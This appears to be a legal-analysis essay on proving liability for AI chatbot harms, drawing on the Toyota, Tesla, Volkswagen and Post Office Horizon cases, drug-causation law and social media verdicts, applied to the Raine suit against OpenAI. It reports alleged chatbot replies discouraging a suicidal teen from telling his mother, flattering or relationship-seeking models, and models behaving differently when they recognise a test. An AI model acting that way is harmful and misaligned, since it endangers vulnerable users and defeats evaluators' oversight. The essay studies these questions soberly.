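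Nobody reproduced the memory error in Bookout's own car, and such an error would have left no trace after the crash. Barr could say only that a software fault was more likely than not the cause. The plaintiffs also had evidence of long skid marks, which suggested that Bookout had been trying to stop. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

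Juries don't give reasons, so no one can say how much the code review mattered. But without it, the plaintiffs would have had only the driver's testimony and skid marks to counter NASA's report. Barr described to the jury a specific way the car could fail, and the civil standard of proof did not require him to reproduce the failure.

### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

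Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and sensor data into a single file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla's servers, according to Electrek (2025). The car then marked its own copy for deletion. During the lawsuit, Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found in an April order that Tesla did have it.

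The plaintiffs discovered this because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how the plaintiffs recovered them in 2024 and enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could launch an update and destroy data. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

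Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, explained the evidence to the jury, and the hacker did not testify. Tesla had asked the judge to exclude Moore and two other experts, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

Both sides used the recovered data, which showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact, which is very little time for a driver who is looking for a phone. The plaintiffs' lawyer therefore had a stronger argument that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road.

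Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to cover the plaintiffs' cost of retrieving it. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant when it asked for a new trial. A person who knew the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

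Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) describes a July brief arguing that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury put most of the blame on McGee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

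Plaintiffs have also had difficulty getting internal test results from Tesla. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a state judge in a different Florida lawsuit penalised the company for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing and then handing them over in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

### Volkswagen on the road

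Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions without seeing any of the company's code. In 2013, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, they put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagen diesels and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

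The BMW was a useful control because it showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road. But the measurements didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, since a faulty part or a badly tuned engine might have produced the same gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after California's regulator had retested the cars and federal officials had threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models. Its software used clues such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise a laboratory test.

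A tester can use the same design on a chatbot by making the same request in an obvious test and in what looks like an ordinary conversation. A difference between the responses would show that the chatbot behaves differently when tested, but not that the developer intended it, since a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

### The Post Office and its computers

Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many of Britain's local post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began giving them an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

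English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster who believed that a shortfall was a Horizon error therefore needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

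Before her trial, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for disclosure about Horizon's problems, but she never got the records that would have helped her most. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The records came out in a civil case that Alan Bates and more than 500 others brought against the Post Office. The Post Office's lawyers at first called Fujitsu's known error log a "red herring", but the claimants' expert used it and thousands of internal fault reports to show that bugs could create false shortfalls. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was far from robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

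The Act did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it, and suggested exempting some routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any stricter rule. Exempting breathalysers is questionable, because when New Jersey's highest court ordered a manufacturer to disclose a breathalyser's source code, outside reviewers found significant errors in it, according to the state's Appellate Division.

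### How far the comparison with AI goes

Barr could tell jurors which task would fail, and FST's reviewers could quote the line of code containing the figure 0.97. Nobody can yet read a large neural network's weights this way, because there are billions of them, a single reply depends on a great many at once, and none is labelled with its purpose. An expert who searched GPT-4o's weights for the reason it allegedly discouraged Adam Raine from confiding in his mother would probably not find it.

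But a chatbot also runs on a good deal of ordinary code, which an expert can read. If OpenAI's software scored Adam's messages for self-harm, as his parents allege, some program received those scores. Its code would show what score, if any, was supposed to interrupt a conversation or alert an employee. An expert could read that threshold as easily as the one in FST, and could also read the system prompt and the rules that decide which model receives a message.

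Bookout had to argue about what her car had done, because the alleged fault left no record. The Raines already have the transcript, so they would use code mainly to show what OpenAI knew and whether it could have prevented the replies.

For that purpose, the error records in the Horizon case are a closer precedent than Barr's code review. AI developers also keep bug reports, user complaints, version histories and pre-release test results. These are much like the materials the New Jersey judges ordered Cybergenetics to produce with its code.

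A developer may reply that no test results exist. In *Mobley*, the applicants asked Workday for the data it had used to check its matching tool for bias. Workday answered that it had no evaluation data because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The applicants pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday said it had tested the tool for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted Workday's answer without looking further. They warn that such rulings reward companies for not testing their products, because there are then no test results to use against them.

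The Tesla plaintiffs could check the company's answer because the police had a computer from the car, but a ChatGPT user has no such computer to examine. Tesla's customers may be losing this advantage. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

People suing AI developers therefore depend more on the company's searches of its own files, which can miss evidence. In *Kadrey*, a witness testifying on Meta's behalf said the company had found no evidence of what it had downloaded from the pirate library LibGen. Cen and colleagues report that Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned of two other internal databases only because a document Meta had produced contained a link to them.

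FST's published description left out the step that mattered, which is a reason to be careful about accepting design documents as a substitute for code. Supervised testing, which Cen and colleagues also suggest, is a better substitute when the system is a neural network, because an expert learns more from running the right version than from reading its weights.

*Chubbs* suggests how the Raines might word such a request. An expert who wrote only that GPT-4o's weights were essential would probably fail. The expert could instead propose running the preserved model on 1,000 different conversations about suicide, first with its original system prompt and then with an added instruction to refuse any discussion of self-harm. If harmful replies fell from 40 to 10, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop, and the family would have evidence that a safer design was available. OpenAI could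 run the test on its own machines while both sides' experts watched, so it would not have to hand over the weights.

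## Showing that the model caused the injury: methods from drug litigation

Even if Adam Raine's parents prove that OpenAI could have released a safer version of GPT-4o, they still have to prove that the version it released contributed to his death. Courts have long faced the same problem with medicines, since a patient who has a heart attack after taking a painkiller might have had one anyway. They ask whether the product can cause that kind of injury (general causation) and whether it caused this particular person's injury (specific causation).

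A claimant who cannot prove general causation loses, even if their personal story is persuasive. People who blamed the heartburn drug Zantac for their cancers argued that some American states do not require this proof, but a Delaware judge, Francis Jones (2026), held in *In re Zantac* that every state does.

### Bendectin and Vioxx

Tens of millions of pregnant women took Bendectin for morning sickness before Merrell Dow stopped selling it in 1983. Two boys with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, sued the company. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects in humans. The boys' experts relied on animal and laboratory studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to harmful substances, and their own reanalysis of the human data. A federal appeals court rejected this evidence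 in 1995. If Bendectin had been causing many birth defects, they should also have become rarer after it left the market, but they did not.

Claimants had much better evidence against Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in September 2004. Merck had run a trial to see whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, randomly assigning people to take either Vioxx or a placebo. Of the 1,287 people on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on the placebo. After allowing for how long people stayed in the trial, those on Vioxx had 1.92 times the risk. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should have differed only by chance in age, diet and everything else besides the drug. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest.

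### What a relative risk says about one person

The 1.92 is a relative risk, the rate of injury among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people not exposed. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people who don't take a drug get a disease, and 15 in every 10,000 who take the drug get it. The relative risk is 1.5. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the drug accounts for the five extra cases. Nobody can tell which five of the 15 patients those are, so the chance that the drug caused any one patient's disease is 5/15, or 33%. For a relative risk RR, this probability of causation is (RR − 1)/RR.

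| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 people who take the drug | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

A civil claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so some courts ask for a relative risk above 2. In the Bendectin case, the appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Texas has a similar rule. In 2011 its Supreme Court threw out a verdict for the family of Leonel Garza, who had taken Vioxx for less than a month before a fatal heart attack, because the family lacked two reliable studies showing a doubled risk for people like him.

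The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx would fall short of this threshold, since its relative risk of 1.92 gives a 48% probability that the drug caused the injury. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.19 to 3.11, which corresponds to probabilities from 16% to 68%. It would be odd to decide a case by whether such an uncertain estimate fell above or below 50%.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins set out a deeper objection in the late 1980s. The formula counts only extra cases, but a drug can also bring forward cases that would have happened anyway. Suppose 10 people would have had heart attacks within ten years without a drug. With the drug, those 10 have them a year earlier, and another 10 people also have heart attacks within the ten years. The relative risk over ten years is 2, so the formula gives 50%, although the drug contributed to all 20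 heart attacks. Courts generally treat hastening a death as causing it, so this undercount could matter in a suicide case.

An average can also hide large differences between people. If a drug multiplies the risk by six for one person in ten and does nothing to the others, the overall relative risk is 1.5. The probability of causation is then 83% for a patient in the sensitive group and zero for everyone else. A claimant who has evidence that they belong to the sensitive group has a strong case, even though the published relative risk is well below 2. Many courts therefore treat a doubled risk as helpful but not essential. A relative risk of 1.2 from several good trials would still prove general causation.

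### From an association to a cause

Random assignment made the Vioxx result easy to interpret. Most claimants have only observational studies, in which people chose whether to take the product. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed a list of considerations for judging whether an association in such studies is causal. They include how large the relative risk is, whether different studies agree and whether illness is more common at higher doses. The only indispensable one is that the exposure must come before the illness.

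A federal appeals court in New York went through the list in July 2026 in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.* (published on FindLaw). Families allege that acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, caused autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children whose mothers took it while pregnant. Some studies have found an association, but women take the drug for fever or pain, which might themselves affect the child, and both conditions run strongly in families. In 2024, Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues studied about 2.5 million Swedish children and found slightly more autism and ADHD among those whose mothers had taken the drug. The difference disappeared when they compared siblings, who share a mother and many of her genes.

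The trial judge had excluded all five of the families' original experts. The appeals court reinstated three because they had used accepted methods on a question that still divides scientists. It upheld the exclusion of the other two because one had gone through Hill's list without properly weighing the considerations against each other, and the other had not explained how he got from the studies to his estimate of a dangerous dose. The court stressed that it was not deciding whether acetaminophen causes either condition.

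Alexander (2026), a defence lawyer, writes in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* that the Second Circuit checked whether the experts' methods were respectable but not whether the experts had applied them reliably to the evidence. The court later refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. Two weeks after the Tylenol ruling, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of general causation experts in a toxic exposure case, *Davis v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2026). Where a family sues may therefore affect whether a jury hears from its expert.

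Courts have disagreed more sharply over Zantac. Its original active ingredient, ranitidine, can break down into NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people. The claimants' experts relied heavily on studies of NDMA from other sources, such as food and factory air, because studies of people who took ranitidine gave them much less support. A federal judge in Florida found the science inadequate in 2022 and threw out more than 50,000 claims. A Delaware judge then admitted the same categories of expert opinion (Brothers and Harmon, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*).

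Delaware's Supreme Court reversed her in July 2025, holding that an expert on general causation must "opine as to the product itself". On April 14, 2026, Jones dismissed every Delaware case filed by December 1, 2025, and refused the claimants' request to improve their experts' reports. Judges in California and Illinois have let similar evidence go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link* (2026). GSK, one of the drug's former owners, had already paid more than $2 billion to settle most of its cases. Boehringer Ingelheim, another former owner, says that claimants failed to prove their case against it in nine jury trials.

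The appeal from the Florida ruling was still pending in April 2026. The judges had seemed willing to revive the claims at the hearing, judging by the headline of Courthouse News Service's *11th Circuit open to reviving class action over heartburn drug* (2025). In July a Florida state appeals court upheld a defence win against a man who blamed Zantac for his prostate cancer, according to the company's lawyers at King & Spalding.

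A chatbot's developer could use the argument that won in Delaware. If a family sues over GPT-4o and the family's expert relies on a study of a companion app, or of a model released a year later, the developer can argue that the expert has no evidence about GPT-4o itself. The family's best reply would be a test showing that GPT-4o and the system in the study give similar answers to similar messages.

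### Ruling out other causes

Once an expert has shown that a product can cause an injury, the expert usually tries to prove specific causation (that the product caused this patient's injury) by listing the possible causes and eliminating the less likely ones. American courts call this differential diagnosis or differential etiology. The expert does not have to eliminate every alternative but does need a reason for preferring one cause over the others. The method works badly for a disease whose causes are mostly unknown, because the expert cannot eliminate a cause that nobody has identified.

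The injury also has to match the one in the studies. Robert Ernst died suddenly in 2001 after taking Vioxx for about eight months, and in 2005 a Texas jury awarded his widow $253 million. An appeals court overturned the entire award in 2008. Clinical trials had linked Vioxx to blood clots, but Ernst had died of an irregular heartbeat, and the court found no adequate evidence that a clot had caused it.

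Antidepressants are a closer parallel to chatbots, because people have sued their makers over suicides. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combined 24 trials involving more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No participants died by suicide. The trials are good evidence that antidepressants can make some young people suicidal, but an expert has to go beyond the trial results to conclude that the drugs can cause their deaths. A Wyoming jury had already attributed deaths to an antidepressant in 2001. Donald Schell had killed three members of his family and himself two days into treatment with Paxil, and the jury found the drug mostly responsible.

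An expert for the Raines would probably carry out a psychological autopsy, which means reconstructing a dead person's state of mind from records and from interviews with people who knew them. The expert could not rule out depression, earlier suicidal thoughts or outside stress as causes, but would not have to. California law requires that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, and a death can have several such factors. Adam's vulnerability does not excuse OpenAI either, because a defendant is generally liable for the harm it causes even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. The expert must still explain why the chatbot probably made a difference to someone who was already at risk.

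For that purpose, the content and timing of particular replies matter more than the total time Adam spent on ChatGPT. If his plans became more definite after the chatbot discouraged him from telling his mother, an expert could connect the change to that reply. If they were already that definite, OpenAI's explanation would be more likely.

### Reports from users

People often learn that a drug may be dangerous from adverse event reports, in which patients or doctors describe an injury that followed its use. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, for concealing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the company's argument that the reports could not matter because there were too few to be statistically significant. It reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short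 of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might want to know about it too.

*Matrixx* concerned what a company must tell investors, and the court did not decide whether Zicam destroyed anyone's sense of smell. Injury reports can prove that a company had warning of a danger, but they are weak evidence of causation because nobody knows how many users had no problem or how many people would have suffered the injury anyway.

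For ChatGPT, the second number is very large. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used it every week. At about the world average suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 1,400 of them would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Altman gave a similar estimate, 1,500 a week, in an interview that September. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. ChatGPT could also be contributing to hundreds of deaths a year without anyone noticing a change in the total.

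A single case report can be strong evidence if it includes a clear physical mechanism. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and began hallucinating after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He said he got the idea after consulting ChatGPT. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and doctors have known for over a century that bromide can cause psychosis. The evidence of the chatbot's role was weaker, because his doctors never saw the conversation.

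Psychiatric reports are harder to interpret. Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could contact her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic drugs. The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily. Doctors pay attention when symptoms go away after a patient stops a drug and return when the patient resumes it, but here too much changed at once to isolate the chatbot's effect.

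### Studies of chatbot users

The best-known trial has a similar weakness. In a study published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. These assignments had small and mixed effects. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who had open-ended conversations.

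The most widely noticed finding was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and saw less of other people. But participants decided for themselves how long to use it, so on this point the trial was an observational study. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but people whose month went badly may have used ChatGPT more as a result. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

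The trial also didn't test anything like the use that the Raines describe. Participants spent an average of about five minutes a day with the chatbot, while Adam allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day, more than 40 times as long. All 981 participants were adults, and at the normal American suicide rate, about 0.01 suicides would be expected among them in four weeks.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users, or a million or more people a week, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their condition. About 1.4% of American adults told a government survey in 2023 that they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with so many users would reach many people in danger. The figures help claimants mainly because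 OpenAI can no longer say that it could not foresee such users.

Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and reported in 2026 that people who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depressed people may use AI more, however. Even if AI caused the whole difference, a relative risk of 1.3 would give a probability of causation of only 23% for a typical depressed user. Also in 2026, researchers led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes described possible harm from using chatbots, most often involving delusions. Staff probably did not ask most patients about chatbots, so 38 is probably an undercount. But obsessive use may have been a symptom of some patients' illness rather than a cause of it.

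Experiments on particular features of a chatbot are more informative. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people who discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users, then randomly assigned more than 3,500 people in several trials to different versions. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but became more attached to them, with no benefit to their mental health. Because participants were randomly assigned, we can attribute these changes to the models, though the changes were much milder than the injuries in the lawsuits.

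Comparing this research with Hill's considerations, as the appeals court listed them, shows how much evidence an expert on chatbots and suicide would have.

| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots and suicide |
|---|---|
| Exposure came first | A transcript can establish this for one person, but a survey taken at one time cannot |
| Strength of the association | The relative risk of suicide is unknown |
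| Agreement between studies | Too few comparable studies to judge |
| More exposure, more harm | Heavier users are lonelier, but loneliness may be the reason they use chatbots more |
| Plausible mechanism | Flattery changes people's judgment in experiments |
| Less harm when exposure stops | Unknown |
| Specific to one kind of injury | No, the lawsuits allege suicide, delusions and violence |
| Fits other knowledge | Encouragement from other people can contribute to suicide |

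An expert could defend the opinion that chatbots can contribute to some suicides, mainly by citing the mechanism, individual transcripts and the comparison with human encouragement. But no expert could honestly give a jury a relative risk, so the family would have serious difficulty proving causation in a court that required evidence of a doubled risk.

### Why chatbots are harder to test than drugs

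A Vioxx tablet contained the same chemical in 2003 as in 2000, but OpenAI changes ChatGPT every few weeks, so a three-year trial would test a product that no longer existed when the results came out. The dose is also hard to define. If researchers measured it in hours of use, a person who spent an hour a day getting help with algebra would count as having had the same exposure as a person whose delusion the same model encouraged for an hour a day.

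People in distress often look for someone to talk to, so heavy chatbot users are, on average, already more distressed than other people when they start. Medicines raise the same problem. People who take antidepressants are more likely to die by suicide than people who don't, largely because depression led them to take the drug. Drug researchers solve this by randomly assigning who gets the drug, but no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that discouraged them from telling their parents.

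Researchers could ethically compare an ordinary chatbot with a more cautious one, but the trial would have to be very large. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 170,000 people in each group for a year. The trial could be smaller if it measured suicidal thoughts instead of deaths, as the antidepressant trials did.

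Developers already run experiments on that scale for commercial reasons. OpenAI has said it tested the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 on a small share of its users before releasing it to everyone. If it chose those users at random, its data could be analyzed like a drug trial's. Suppose the company's software flagged 390 of 200,000 people on the new version for suicidal planning in a week, compared with 300 of 200,000 on the old version. The relative risk would be 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 trials.

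A family could ask for those counts in discovery without seeing anyone's messages. OpenAI could reasonably answer that people may confide more in a chatbot that seems warmer, so the flags increase while the danger stays the same. An expert could test that explanation by checking whether people who had already used the words "suicide" or "kill myself" before the experiment went on to write more definite plans under one version than under another. OpenAI may not have stored enough data for this, or may have run the experiment too briefly.

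### What a jury made of social media

Juries have begun to decide similar questions about social media without waiting for better experimental evidence. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had caused her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial in Los Angeles, ABA Journal reported, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

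K.G.M.'s lawyers called Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, to explain how features such as endless scrolling can keep a child's attention much as a drug does. They also questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram. Jurors saw internal documents about attracting children below the minimum age of 13 and heard about a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. The survey found that parental supervision did little to help teenagers control their use, and that teenagers with stressful lives had more trouble controlling it. K.G.M. could use that last finding to argue that Meta knew which children were most at risk, while Meta could use it to argue that stress at home explained her problems.

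Meta made that argument, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers used her viewing history, which showed she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. A chatbot developer can use its logs the same way against a claimant who exaggerates.

In March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. Nobody had given the jurors a relative risk for Instagram and depression that would satisfy a Texas court. They had to decide only whether each company's conduct was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s injuries. *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) predicts that causation will be messier in these cases than it was with tobacco, but points out that courts were able to handle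 tobacco cases even though smokers also had other illnesses and risks.

On June 9 Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that design features had caused the harm regardless of what content K.G.M. saw. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., says the judge also found enough evidence that Instagram's features were a "substantial factor". At this stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, so Kuhl did not have to agree with it. By July both companies were appealing, according to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

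K.G.M.'s lawsuit was the first of three test cases. The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict in Social Media Addiction* gave July 27 as the date for the second trial. A verdict on one woman's history can't settle general causation for the thousands of other plaintiffs, and another jury could weigh the same experts' testimony differently.

A New Mexico jury took less than a day to find against Meta that same March, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. The state had accused Meta of misleading consumers about children's safety, and it did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. It relied on internal messages, child safety experts and an undercover investigation. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations.

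### Suicide as an intervening act, and speech

K.G.M. was alive to testify, but in a suicide case the developer has a further defence, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. A California appeals court set out the state's rule for negligence in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant whose carelessness leaves someone mentally ill is responsible for that person's suicide if the person could not control the impulse, but generally not if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped.

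The months of planning in Adam's messages could help OpenAI argue that he understood what he was doing and had a choice. A psychiatrist for the family might answer that severe depression can destroy someone's ability to resist an impulse while leaving them able to plan. The family can also argue that a chatbot's safeguards are supposed to prevent suicide, so it would make little sense for a suicide to excuse the company when those safeguards fail. That argument is persuasive if the company had specific warnings about the user, but less so if it knew only that some of its 800 million users must be suicidal. OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that a church's pastors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled.

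Free speech is the other large obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for the suicide of their 19-year-old son, who had been listening to them. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the musicians could not have foreseen the death. Unlike songs released to the public, a chatbot's replies go to one person, who may have just described a plan for suicide. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her suicidal boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence.

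The social media companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* predicts that AI developers will get less protection from it, because the model writes the harmful text itself. The law firm expects developers to depend more on the First Amendment, though courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

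Kuhl could reject both defences because K.G.M. blamed features that work the same way whatever a child is watching. The Raines can make a similar case about ChatGPT's memory, or about how it will continue a conversation for hours. Design is much harder to separate from content when the complaint is that the chatbot told Adam not to leave a sign for his family to find, because the harm came from the words. If the family leaves those words out to avoid a free speech defence, it gives up its best evidence of causation. Its lawyers will probably argue that the reply resulted from OpenAI's alleged design decision in May 2024 to stop having the model refuse to discuss self-harm. They would then need an expert to show that a model with the old rule would have ended the conversation.

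## Expert witnesses and whether courts admit them

Adam Raine's parents will probably need several experts: one to test how the model behaves, a psychiatrist to connect its replies to his death, and someone from the industry to tell jurors what a careful developer does. A judge decides which of them the jury hears. No judge appears to have ruled yet on an outsider's test of how a chatbot answers suicidal users, so lawyers must rely on the general rules and a few decisions about other AI evidence.

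### What Rule 702 asks of a chatbot test

In federal courts, the expert has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A 2023 amendment made explicit that these requirements must be met under a "more likely than not" standard. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which are for the jury.

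Courts judge reliability using factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the Bendectin case. They ask whether the method can be tested, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether its field generally accepts it. Judges can give these factors different weights or add others.

Suppose an expert sends a model 1,000 messages written as if by suicidal teenagers, and 30 of the replies discourage the writer from telling a parent. This finding is testable, because the developer can send the same messages and may get a different rate. If a psychologist instead read some transcripts and called the chatbot manipulative, nobody could run a test to contradict that opinion.

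The error rate has two parts, sampling error and disagreement about what counts as discouragement, and experts may be tempted to report only the first, which is easier. Sampling error gives an interval from about 2% to 4.3% if the messages are independent. If two clinicians both marked 24 replies as harmful and disagreed about another 12, the observed rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 3.6% before accounting for sampling error. Membership inference does much worse on this factor because nobody can measure its error rate for a closed model.

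Peer review is harder to get. Journals can take a year to publish a study, by which time the developer may have withdrawn the model, and a test that relies on sealed evidence may never be published. The expert can still follow the design of a published study, such as the RAND study of suicide questions. When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave particular weight to whether experts had done their research before being hired to testify. An academic who was already testing chatbots before the lawsuit therefore has an advantage over one who started afterwards.

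The developer's weakest objection should be that the expert's method lacks general acceptance, since AI companies test their own models by sending them many prompts and grading the replies. OpenAI would struggle to call that method unscientific after publishing results from it, and would do better to challenge the expert's conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. An expert who tested the API and then testified about what Adam saw in the app would risk exclusion on that ground.

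The Raines are suing in a California state court, which does not apply *Daubert*. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), judges there exclude expert opinions that are speculative or that rest on material an expert could not reasonably rely on. For new scientific techniques, California also requires general acceptance among scientists. The family could argue that counting harmful replies in a sample is not a new technique. An expert who claimed to find the cause of a reply in the model's internal activity would have more trouble getting that testimony admitted.

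### Records that let someone else repeat the test

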